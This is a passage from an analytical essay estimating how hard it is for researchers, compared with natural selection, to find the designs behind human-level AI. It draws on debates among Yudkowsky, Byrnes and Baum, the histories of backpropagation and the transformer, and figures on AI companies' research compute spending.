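Researchers can start again because they can imagine a design before anyone has built it. Natural selection can't work towards a design that will be useful only later. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the freely rotating wheel. Such wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times. One spins inside ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes most of a cell's ATP. A wheel made of living tissue seems especially hard to evolve, because there are few useful intermediate stages between a leg and a wheel. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and axle and fix problems in the design before cutting any wood.

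Yudkowsky turns this into a general claim about difficulty curves, which show how much work each further gain in intelligence takes. He argues that the curve for engineers should lie below the curve for natural selection at every level, because engineers have foresight, can reason backwards from a goal, and can reuse abstractions from other problems. He expects these abilities to carry engineers past points where mutation and recombination get stuck, and does not expect natural selection to get past points where engineers are stuck. He asks the reader to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had only a 4 per cent chance of catching on, and needed a thousand generations to do so. He grants natural selection "a significant head start", but finds it less intimidating after working out how slowly even a good variant spreads.

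Two of his examples of hard steps, complex cells and many-celled bodies, each took about a billion years to evolve, but engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. Another is the origin of life, which began with self-replication, and engineers have not yet built a machine that fully replicates itself.

### Does the bound hold?

A simple defence of the claim is that engineers can always fall back on natural selection's method. Chemists already do this. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, first tried to improve an enzyme by working out which changes would help. Enzymes proved too complicated for that, so she made random changes to the gene, had bacteria produce the variants and kept the best. After three rounds she had an enzyme that worked 256 times better than the original in an industrial solvent. It had ten mutations,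 and nobody could have worked out their combined effect in advance.

But Arnold could copy natural selection because bacteria are cheap to grow and her test was quick. Yudkowsky's bound compares two searchers who put in equal effort and can run the same tests at the same price. Researchers can't run natural selection's tests at the same price, because nobody had to pay for the 26 billion lives between ape and human or for the world in which they were tested.

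Suppose that each trial takes 10^24 FLOP, the earlier estimate for one life, and that researchers' knowledge makes each of their trials a thousand times as productive as one of nature's. They would still need 26 million trials, which would take as much computation as 52,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's. If their knowledge made each trial a million times as productive, which corresponds to 20 bits of advance knowledge about where to look, they would need the computation of only about 52 such runs. Yudkowsky's bound is true in both cases, but the search is hopeless in the first and almost feasible in the second. Tests that took less computation would reduce both figures.

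Yudkowsky himself raises another objection, that the engineers' curve could lie below natural selection's everywhere and still have a different shape, so that they quickly reached the level of *Homo erectus* and then progressed very slowly. He accepts that this is possible, but thinks a specific irregularity with no evidence behind it is improbable. He again compares an ape-like mind to a cake that lacks only its icing, and argues that anyone who had baked the cake should be able to make the icing.

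The history of AI supports irregular curves more than he allows. Computers beat the world chess champion long before any robot could cross rough ground as well as a goat, and they wrote fluent essays before they could reliably clear a table. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that skills evolution spent a very long time on, such as seeing and moving, are often hard to engineer, while recent human skills such as formal reasoning can be easy. Engineers therefore don't produce abilities in the same order as natural selection did. They may get some of the recent skills early and easily, but they can't then assume that they are close to engineering the older ones.

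### Could people write the learning algorithm themselves?

Byrnes gives a more specific reason for optimism. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he begins with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, which programmers wrote, adjusts an inner one, which plays the game. Some people expect human-level AI to arise the way they think evolution produced the brain, with a huge automated search as the outer algorithm and a mind as the inner one. The programmers would not know how that mind learned anything.

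Byrnes thinks people will design the learning algorithm themselves. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the source code, a childhood to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained program, while the engineers who write the code take evolution's place. He points out that people have usually borrowed from biology in this way. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but they designed their gliders themselves instead of evolving them over thousands of generations. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms directly, including convolutional networks, which recognise images, and temporal-difference learning, which improves predictions of future reward by comparing each prediction with the next.

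He argues that the division of labour should stay this way because automated search is best at finding algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture messy facts such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take a supercomputer weeks to test once, but it works by a few general principles: patterns tend to recur, things consist of other things, and what belongs together is usually close together in time and space.

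Byrnes has argued elsewhere that the brain's learning algorithm can't be much more specialised than that. People can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed where our ancestors evolved. The algorithm therefore can't depend on inborn knowledge of rockets and must rely on very general assumptions about the world. He doubts that such an algorithm could be too intricate for people to understand.

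The time each trial takes also limits how much an automated search could contribute. Byrnes expects a candidate mind to need weeks or months, perhaps more than a year, to learn enough for a fair test. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 candidates at once, each for a month, and learns only whether each is better than the current design. In ten years it will have run 12,000 trials and learned at most 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. Natural selection, at one bit per generation, would have stored about 22 times as much between ape and human. Byrnes thinks programmers would inspect each result, guess what had gone wrong and change the code rather than wait for such a search.

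Byrnes's last argument is that an algorithm found by automated search would run more slowly than one written by a programmer. If the search needs a way to sort lists inside a neural network, it has to build one out of matrix multiplications. A programmer who knew that the system had to sort lists would use the computer's own fast instructions for comparing numbers. Byrnes expects the difference to be several orders of magnitude. One commenter thinks the slowdown would be far less than tenfold, because engineers can choose a network that suits their hardware, but nobody in the discussion offers a measurement.

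### How many principles does the cortex use?

Some anatomical evidence supports the idea that there are few principles to find. The neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, does most of our complex thinking. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that many neuroscientists think its structure is relatively simple and much the same throughout, an idea known as cortical uniformity. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally processes sound. The region developed many of the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less sharply than usual.

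Byrnes builds on this in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He proposes that the cortex, the cerebellum and a deeper structure called the striatum begin life with almost no built-in knowledge, and that the brainstem and hypothalamus supply the inborn drives that steer their learning. If he is right, engineers need to reinvent only the part that learns, and can write their own goals for it. They don't need to copy instincts about spiders or the circuit that controls the heart, or understand everything in an adult brain. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, he compares this to training an image-recognition network, which people can do without understanding everything the trained network does.

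Other neuroscientists attribute more of the brain's design to genes. Anthony Zador, in an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says that animals rely on structures they were born with, and that inborn circuits make it much easier for children to learn language. He contrasts animals with AI systems, which have to learn everything from scratch. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes and rejects a stronger version of this view, in which the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and any general learning happens only in certain parts.

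Adam Marblestone, in *A lightly-edited email conversation*, takes a middle position. He had written an essay with Gary Marcus and Tom Dean that questioned cortical uniformity, but he agrees that the brain may use only a small number of algorithms. He calls this an open question and "definitely not a crazy idea". Even 20 or 30 basic processes would count as a small number in that discussion, because neuroscientists could hope to understand all of them and how they interact.

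Even if everyone accepted cortical uniformity, it would not settle whether human-level AI is easy to find. The mouse cortex has a broadly similar plan, so the common principles were in place long before the step from ape to human. Even if the brain's learning algorithm is simple enough to understand at once, researchers may try a great many plausible but wrong algorithms before they find it.

### Has automated search already won?

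One commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored the "bitter lesson", the name that the AI researcher Richard Sutton gave in 2019 to a pattern he saw in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while, and then general methods that use growing computing power overtake it. The programmer George Hotz applies this to self-driving cars in *where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024). Human DNA contains nothing about traffic cones, and drivers learn about them from experience, so he thinks a car's code shouldn't contain anything about them either.

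Byrnes accepts Sutton's lesson but denies that it counts against him. The lesson is that programmers shouldn't write down facts about the world, such as the colour of tyres, when a program could learn them. They can follow it and still write learning algorithms, as he says people did in every one of Sutton's success stories. Hotz's example fits this reading, because neither the DNA nor the code needs to mention traffic cones, but both have to specify something that can learn what a cone is.

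The commenter also cited searches that had found learning algorithms, including one by John Co-Reyes and colleagues that arrived at temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that people had done most of the designing in that case. He said the search filled in one formula inside a large program that people had written, using building blocks that the researchers had made broad enough to express the algorithms they already knew.

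GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a harder case for Byrnes. Its programmers trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it also learned to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). One critic counts this ability as a learning algorithm, and automated search produced it. Byrnes doubted that it could go far enough. He argued that reading a few examples resembles making sense of a new situation, while mastering linear algebra means adding layer upon layer of new concepts, which requires the system to change its weights. The critic suggested that the system could keep what it learned in an external memory instead.

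Developers have since given language models much longer inputs and ways to save notes, as the critic proposed. Byrnes still maintains, in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, that today's language models are not human-level AI, and that tests of "book smarts" hide large gaps in their ability to plan and act on their own over long periods. So the two sides have not settled whether these systems have the kind of learning that matters. But people did not design GPT-3's ability to learn from examples the way they designed temporal-difference learning, which weakens the argument that future advances in learning must come from human designers because past ones did.

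Another commenter objected to the comparison with aircraft. He argued that machine learning, unlike the development of aircraft, already depends on enormous automated searches, and that its trained programs have improved greatly with little change to the procedures that train them. He conceded that attempts to make machines discover how to learn had progressed slowly, but he took this to suggest that a fully automatic route would take about 10^33 operations rather than 10^28, not that it would fail. 10^33 is about a twenty-sixth of the estimate for replaying the step from ape to human.

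Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues that researchers should invest more in simulated evolution because he thinks intelligence is too complex to design by hand. He adds that human researchers, unlike natural selection, follow trends. If most of them refine the same popular method, they may all get stuck on the same local peak while better designs go untested. But he admits that evolutionary algorithms have so far brought only limited improvements to machine learning and that designs with a human in the loop usually perform better.

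Anyone simulating evolution also has to decide where to start. Starting from something simple, such as a digital chemistry, requires few assumptions but leaves almost everything to the search. Starting later saves computation, but the designer must first specify a complicated animal. Hannun adds the complexity of the starting organism to the time evolution still needed from that point, and looks for the smallest total. By his own rough judgement of complexity, the best starting point is simple many-celled organisms.

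### Baum's case for evolution

By that stage, genomes already had ways of producing useful variants, and Baum bases much of his case on this. He defines understanding a subject as the ability to quickly produce programs for new problems in that subject. By that definition, he says, evolution understands what it is doing. A single mutation can give a fly legs in place of antennae, or the extra pair of wings mentioned earlier.

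When a limb develops, for example, muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there and grow with use, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. One mutation can therefore lengthen the bones, and the rest of the limb adjusts. Baum suggests that software engineers writing the code for a limb might instead specify the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately. A mutation that lengthened the bones would then be useless without a matching change in each of the other three systems. If each matching change had a one-in-a-million chance of turning up, all three would turn up together once in 10^18 tries.

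*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* makes a similar point about bacteria, which can take in DNA that has already worked in other bacteria. Larger organisms limit random changes to their genomes and have more elaborate ways of bringing in new DNA. To that extent, past success shapes the candidates evolution produces, so its search isn't blind.

Baum's word "understands" is still too strong. The second pair of wings lacks proper flight muscles, so the four-winged fly is well organised but flies badly, if at all. The way animals develop reflects what helped their ancestors and makes a mutation more likely to produce a working animal, but it doesn't indicate which mutation will improve thinking. Natural selection therefore had better candidates than random letters would have supplied, but it could not aim for better thinking.

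People know the goal, but Baum thinks they can't see how their own minds reach it. He compares this with using Microsoft Word. You know why you open it and what you expect it to do, but little about its code. Similarly, you can recognise a chair and explain why you wanted to find one, but you can't observe the procedure you used to recognise it. Baum calls the thing you can name a *concept* and the hidden procedure a *module*. Researchers who try to build AI by examining their own thoughts can list the concepts but don't find the modules.

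Baum believes that there are a great many modules and that they are ingenious. He thinks each would take at least as much work to figure out as a doctoral dissertation, and some might take much more. The modules must also fit together, and he thinks people are not competent to write robust programs for such complicated problems. His example is Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU, from around 1970, could hold a conversation about a small world of toy blocks. Baum considered it particularly well crafted, yet Winograd later co-wrote a book explaining why it was impossible to write a program that understands. Baum also argues from NP-hardness, but that argument doesn't settle the matter.

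The dissertation argument is weaker than it sounds. If the mind had 10,000 modules and each took one person five years, 10,000 researchers could finish them all in five years, and a large company employs more people than that. But nobody has a list of the modules, so the topics couldn't be assigned, and a few much harder modules could hold up the whole project. Whether such a list exists depends on a question that Marblestone calls open, which is whether the genome specifies thousands of clever mechanisms or a few general ones, with learning building the rest. Baum's pessimism is reasonable in the first case, but in the second, researchers wouldn't have to write most of the modules.

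Baum planned a design tool to put his idea of a guided search into practice. A person would name a concept, give examples of it and say how to score an attempt, and the tool would evolve a module that met the description. The tool would add each finished module to its instruction set, so that later searches and human programmers could use it as a single step. If a search failed, the person would define simpler concepts first. Inside the tool, pieces of code would compete in a simulated economy, where those that helped to solve a problem would earn payment and unhelpful ones would go out of business. Baum had already tried the approach on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

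Half of this plan has worked in modern machine learning. People choose the examples and the scoring method, and an automated search finds the details that they couldn't write themselves. But the search is usually gradient descent, a form of hill climbing that adjusts every weight at once, rather than simulated evolution. Developers also usually train one large network on everything and let it form its own internal parts, instead of dividing a mind into named concepts and training a module for each.

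### The two searchers compared

Researchers and natural selection each have advantages the other lacks. Some entries in the table are well established, while others depend on how minds work.

| | Natural selection | Researchers | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Mutation and recombination in a well-organised genome | Theories, earlier designs and guesses | The sources are established, but nobody knows how good the guesses are |
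| Number tested at once | Perhaps 100,000 on our branch | A few large systems and many small ones | The large gap in full-sized tests is established |
| Cost and realism of a test | A whole life in the real world | Minutes to months, mostly on artificial tasks | It is conjecture that the cheap tests detect what matters |
| Combining distant ideas | Mostly within one species | Across all fields | Established |
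| Copying the brain | Inherited an ape's brain | Can study brains but not yet copy a human one | It is conjecture that study will reveal the algorithm |

Researchers learn more from each full-sized test, which partly makes up for running so few. Natural selection depended only on how many descendants each individual left, but researchers can watch a system improve, stop a bad run after an hour and look inside the network to find out why it failed. They can also make two changes at once when neither helps by itself. A particular pair of mutations might have taken more than 100 million years to appear in our ancestors, but a programmer can make two changes to a system in an afternoon, provided that someone has thought of them.

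Researchers save money mainly by running small experiments. According to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the most effective known use of a fixed computing budget is to train one big model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Developers can first use small models to tune the training process, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. This works well when improvements in small models carry over to large ones. But if a design helps only once a system is large, as culture may have helped only animals with nearly human abilities, it will look worthless in small experiments.

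Researchers' freedom to combine ideas is easier to demonstrate. Genetic recombination works within a species, so an improvement in our ancestors' brains could not spread to chimpanzees. Ideas move much more easily between fields. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by gradually removing noise, using mathematics from the physics of how particles spread out. This advantage shrinks when researchers all read the same papers and draw on the same few fields.

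Copying the brain is the least certain of the researchers' advantages. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, yet decades later they were still working out how those neurons produce the worm's behaviour. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly the neurons affect one another or how those effects change with experience. Yudkowsky thinks people often overstate the role of reverse-engineering in AI, but he sees it as a fallback if engineers get stuck below the level of a mouse for reasons nobody understands, since they could still study mice.

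## How much searching have short designs in machine learning cost people?

Byrnes is optimistic partly because of the learning algorithms that people have already written by hand. Three of the most important designs in machine learning fit on a few pages, and we know roughly when each became possible and when somebody found it.

Almost every neural network learns by backpropagation. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the error in the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would reduce that error. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who writes teaching software, implemented it in only about 100 lines of Python.

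The mathematics of backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, which *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces to Leibniz in 1676. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson applied the rule step by step to control problems around 1960, and Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general method in a master's thesis in 1970, with FORTRAN code but no mention of neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed its connection to neural networks in 1974 and published an application in 1981. The method became popular only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way form useful internal representations.

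Some of these people did not know of the others. David Parker published the method in 1985, and according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of his work only after discovering the method itself. Few people appreciated Werbos's work until Parker found it. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) adds Yann LeCun to the list of discoverers, also in 1985. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) cites an interview in which Hinton said that many people had invented backpropagation before his 1986 paper.

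Residual connections are an even shorter design. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a network with 56 layers made more errors on its own training data than one with 20. This was odd, because the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged. To make that easy, the researchers added each block's input to its output, so that the block computed x + f(x) instead of f(x). They then trained a network with 152 layers. The LSTM, a network for sequences that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, already used addition to carry information forward in time. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues published the highway network, a similar but more complicated design, some months before He's paper.

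Today's language models use the transformer, a design that eight researchers, mostly at Google, published in 2017. For each piece of text, it calculates which other pieces are relevant and mixes in information from them, an operation called attention. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to a translation network in 2014, but that network still read one word at a time. The transformer dropped the word-by-word reading and combined attention with residual connections and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a workable range. In 2026 Karpathy published a program that trains a small transformer in about 200 lines, including the code for backpropagation.

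| Design | Short working version | Main parts known | Whole found | Independent versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | About 100 lines | 1962 | 1970, then 1974–86 for neural networks | Werbos, Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group |
| Residual connection | One addition per block | 1997 | 2015 | Highway networks, a close relative |
| Transformer | About 200 lines | 2016 | 2017 | No full copy known, but Schmidhuber had a simplified form of attention in the early 1990s |

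At 40 characters a line, Karpathy's 200-line program comes to 8 kilobytes, a quarter of the rough figure for the strongly selected genetic changes between ape and human. Both figures are conditional description lengths, which means they leave out the information in what was already there, a computer that runs Python in the first case and an ape in the second.

The residual connection shows how much knowledge can shorten a search. Suppose that a program of 8,000 characters lacks only "x+" in one place. With 95 characters on the keyboard, there are about 72 million ways to insert two characters together. If each took an hour to test, one machine would need about 8,000 years to try them all. Kaiming He and colleagues were puzzled that adding layers made networks perform worse, and this led them to the right kind of change.

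Several people discovered backpropagation separately, so anyone with the right training could have found it. If Rumelhart's group had never met, Parker's or LeCun's version would probably have spread instead, perhaps a few years later. But these discoveries don't tell us how much searching it took. Someone who spent 1975 on a learning method that failed probably published nothing about it, and we don't know how many short designs remain undiscovered.

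The dates also show that people can find a design long before they recognise its value. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer could not learn even the "exclusive or" function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Interest in neural networks fell sharply, so when Linnainmaa published the solution a year later, few people were looking for it. Hinton recalled that machine-learning researchers lost interest again after 1986 because a rival method recognised handwritten digits better. Researchers had the design for decades before they had the computers and data to show its value.

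### What share of the money goes on searching?

Companies now leave a better record, because they have to pay for their experiments. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had spent its computing budget in 2024. Press reports of documents for investors gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running finished models and $1 billion for research. The accounts spread the research bill over several years. Epoch AI assumed two, which makes the full bill $2 billion. It added this to the training figure to get $5 billion for research and development, because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished research from training.

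Only about $500 million of this paid for final training runs, the runs that produced the models OpenAI released. Most of that went on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million.

A rival with the complete recipes could have paid $500 million for the final runs and skipped most of the other $4.5 billion. In this sense, OpenAI spent up to nine times as much on finding out what to build as on building it. The true ratio is lower because the $4.5 billion also covered other things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list these, including artificial training data, which the rival might have to generate too, and models that OpenAI never released. They also note that chips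 sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments' share of computation may be smaller than their share of spending.

Denain and Wu extended the comparison to two Chinese companies that published their accounts to sell shares. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. A company that can copy what the leaders have learned should need fewer experiments, and MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not. However, about 40 per cent of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs comes from one video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Experiments therefore seem to take a large share of research computing at AI companies in general, but it is too early to say how much a company saves by copying the leaders.

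Open projects give clearer figures. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the chip time behind Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development, meaning trial runs, failures and comparisons, took 82 per cent of it, even without counting the time spent generating artificial data. The share was about half for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages in modern training, each of which needs its own experiments. In the stage where they chose the mixture of data, development took 97.5 per cent of the computing.

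The French laboratory Kyutai kept a fuller record of Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, went through the logs of 3,534 training runs over nine months. Designing and tuning used 71 per cent of the computing, while debugging and failed runs used almost 14 per cent and training the final versions used less than 4 per cent. The part of Moshi that resembled existing language models took 6.5 times as much computing in total as its final run. For the main speech model, which had no close precedent, the total was about 40 times that of its final run. This is only one project, but it suggests that the amount of computing spent on search depends heavily on how new the design is. An estimate for an unfamiliar kind of AI could be far too low if it were based on the computing needed to develop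 another language model.

These figures also leave out researchers' pay, which accounts for around a third of the cost of training a model, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Spending on research computing has kept growing. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

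### Do new ideas cost more than old ones?

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth that industries achieved with the number of researchers behind it. Chip makers have doubled the density of their chips about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 20 doublings, that means each one needed roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the last. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in the other products and firms they studied.

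Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether percentage growth is the right measure of research progress. Every doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all the earlier doublings together, so researchers who keep the percentage constant are making ever larger absolute improvements. If human-level AI needs a fixed number of insights, we would want to know how much research effort each insight takes, which a growth rate doesn't measure.

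With this caution, we can do the same calculation for language models. Progress here usually means algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a better method needs less computation to train a model to the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled each year. They estimate that research effort also roughly tripled each year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold and the supply of chips a little over threefold. If both triple each year, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort per year as the one before. On these figures, the research effort needed for each doubling is growing much faster than it did in chip-making.

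However, the result depends on a rate of progress that nobody has measured well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale and estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, if effort triples each year, each doubling of efficiency needs only 1.5 times as much effort as the last. But their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending mainly on which family of models they used to judge how much extra computation helps. At the top of that range, each doubling would need about 20 per cent more effort than the last, almost the same as in chip-making. Companies may also have tripled their effort because investors offered them the money, rather than because progress required it.

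*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 individual innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation in the experiments that each original paper reported. Nine innovations needed hardly any, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its answer. Among the rest, the computation behind a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. A dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computation each year, so the cost of that computation nearly doubled annually. Some of this growth may reflect habit rather than need, because researchers with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments.

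### Why small experiments can miss a good idea

If an improvement shows up only in large models, researchers may have to run large experiments to find it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) concluded that new algorithms had a negligible effect on how quickly models improve with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training models with and without various innovations. In small models, the innovations together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten, and most individually reduced it by less than a factor of two.

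The transformer was different because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. In these experiments, a model's avoidable error fell as a power of the computation used to train it, and the power was larger for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the computation used to train a notable model in 2023, and estimate that even an early transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM.

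This increases the computation needed for a trial. Suppose a new design needs twice as much computation as the old one when tested at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. It matches the old design at 10^19 FLOP and is four times as efficient at 10^21. A laboratory that screens ideas at 10^18 FLOP will reject the design. If it screens them at 10^20 instead, it will find that the design is twice as efficient, but each trial will use 100 times as much computation, so the same computing budget will cover only a hundredth as many ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such designs could exist, though the transformer was already ahead in their small tests.

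Small experiments have already misled the field once. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing extra computation between model size and training data, which favoured larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The correct rule fits in one sentence, but replacing the wrong one took about two years and many expensive training runs. Later researchers blamed the error partly on the small models used in the first study.

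Laboratories can limit the expense by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues did this with transformers of no more than 29 million weights, and could already see that the transformer and LSTM curves had different slopes. They then extrapolated those curves a long way, which is the weak point of their study. They also admit that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check whether progress depends on scale.

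If Gundlach and colleagues are right, rising efficiency is also a poor measure of how many ideas researchers have found. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows whenever someone builds a bigger computer, even if nobody discovers anything new. Researchers would have found fewer important ideas than we would infer from the efficiency figures, and each would have taken more work to find.

### How much work went into the transformer?

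Barnett estimates that the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all on one machine with eight graphics chips. At full speed, that machine would have needed five and a half days. A human brain would do as much computation in 11 hours, at the 10^15 FLOP per second assumed earlier. Barnett stresses that the estimate is a lower limit on the computation people used, because it leaves out failed attempts, early explorations and all the work the paper built on.

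To allow for the missing work, we have to guess how many people did it. We can roughly estimate how many experiments a researcher runs from Kyutai's records. The Moshi paper has eight authors. If they did all the work and nothing else for nine months, that makes six researcher-years and about 600 training runs per researcher per year. Suppose the transformer paper's eight authors each spent half a year on it, 500 people worked on neural translation and similar problems in the three years before, and an average of 2,000 people worked on neural networks between 1986 and 2017.

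| Work counted as part of the search | Researcher-years | Training runs | Hominin lives per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' own project | 4 | 2,400 | 11 million |
| Neural translation and similar work, 2014–17 | 1,500 | 900,000 | 29,000 |
| All neural-network research, 1986–2017 | 60,000 | 36 million | 700 |

Any of these figures could be several times too high or too low, and the last count of runs is probably too high because early computers were slow. I think the second row is the fairest comparison with the 26 billion lives between ape and human, because both searches started from something that already worked. Natural selection started with an ape, and the researchers of 2014 started with backpropagation, the LSTM and a good idea of its flaws.

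Even 36 million runs of blind guessing would cover only about 25 bits, and a 200-line program is about 64,000 bits long. So researchers can't have found the transformer by trying whole programs at random, and natural selection can't have found the human brain that way either. The researchers had graded feedback, a library of parts, and reasons for trying one thing before another.

But a training run and a life are very different trials. A run usually tests one change to one program, often for a few hours and on a single task. A life tested a whole genome, which differed from a neighbour's in many variants, so a population could test thousands of variants at once. It also tested that genome on everything from finding food to getting on with relatives. By the earlier estimate, a life used 10^24 FLOP, which is 25,000 times the computation in all the experiments of the transformer paper. On the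 other hand, a researcher who sees a run fail can drop a whole family of similar ideas, whereas lives were not planned using the results of earlier ones, so harmful mutations recurred.

The results differ too. Natural selection's trials ended with a creature that could run its own life, while the transformer was a better way to translate sentences that turned out to be good for much else. So we can't say that people achieved the same thing as natural selection with 29,000 times fewer trials. The estimate shows only that a short and very useful design in machine learning can take a few thousand researcher-years or less to find, once its parts exist.

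### Were these the easy ones?

We know how much searching backpropagation and the transformer took because people found them. If human-level AI needs an ingredient that is a thousand times harder to find, it would still be missing today, and the record of past successes would look the same. Gundlach and colleagues give this worry some support. They attribute 88 per cent of the progress they can account for (on a logarithmic scale) to just two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the corrected rule for using data. So progress may depend on rare discoveries, and the next one could take much more searching.

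At least one well-known problem has also gone a long time without a short solution. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described what is now called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses much of what it learned from the first. Developers get round this by training on old and new material together, or by letting a model keep notes. But no method of learning continually from experience has become standard the way backpropagation has.

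The usual reply is that every ingredient was missing until somebody found it. In 1969 a critic could have said that the hard part was training a network with several layers, which nobody knew how to do. A master's student published the method a year later. A more recent example is the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues count them as a notable algorithmic improvement. Barnett adds that half of the 36 innovations he lists took no more computation than OpenAI used in 2019 to train GPT-2, a model that is tiny by current standards. But his list contains only successes, so we can't learn much from it about the ingredients that are still missing.

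A better reply is that research effort is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though part of that pays for serving customers. If the whole field's effort triples every year, next year's effort will be twice all earlier effort combined. Finding an ingredient that needed ten times as much searching as everyone has done so far would then take only about two more years. One that needed a thousand times as much would take a little over six, but by then a workforce of 5,000 researchers would have to have grown to 5 million, with a proportional increase in chips and electricity. Growth on that scale is hard to imagine as long as people do most of the searching.

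## How far does knowledge shorten an automated search for algorithms?

Computers already do part of the search for algorithms, and they can log every candidate they test. We can therefore often count how many attempts an automated search took to find a short design, whereas for human researchers we can only guess. We can also often see how the count changes when somebody builds more knowledge into the starting point.

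### Starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, set out to evolve learning algorithms while supplying as little knowledge as they could. Each candidate was a program with three functions, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from each example. The programs were built from 65 operations that pupils typically learn by the end of secondary school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. Derivatives were not included, so a program could follow a gradient only if evolution assembled the calculation from simpler steps.

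The search started with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it removed the oldest program, picked ten others at random, copied the best of them and usually mutated the copy. A mutation inserted or deleted one instruction, replaced a whole function with random instructions, or changed one detail of an instruction, such as the memory slot it read from. To test a program, the system trained it on a small task, such as distinguishing two kinds of tiny pictures, and then measured its accuracy on examples it had not been trained on. The program's score was its median accuracy over several such tasks.

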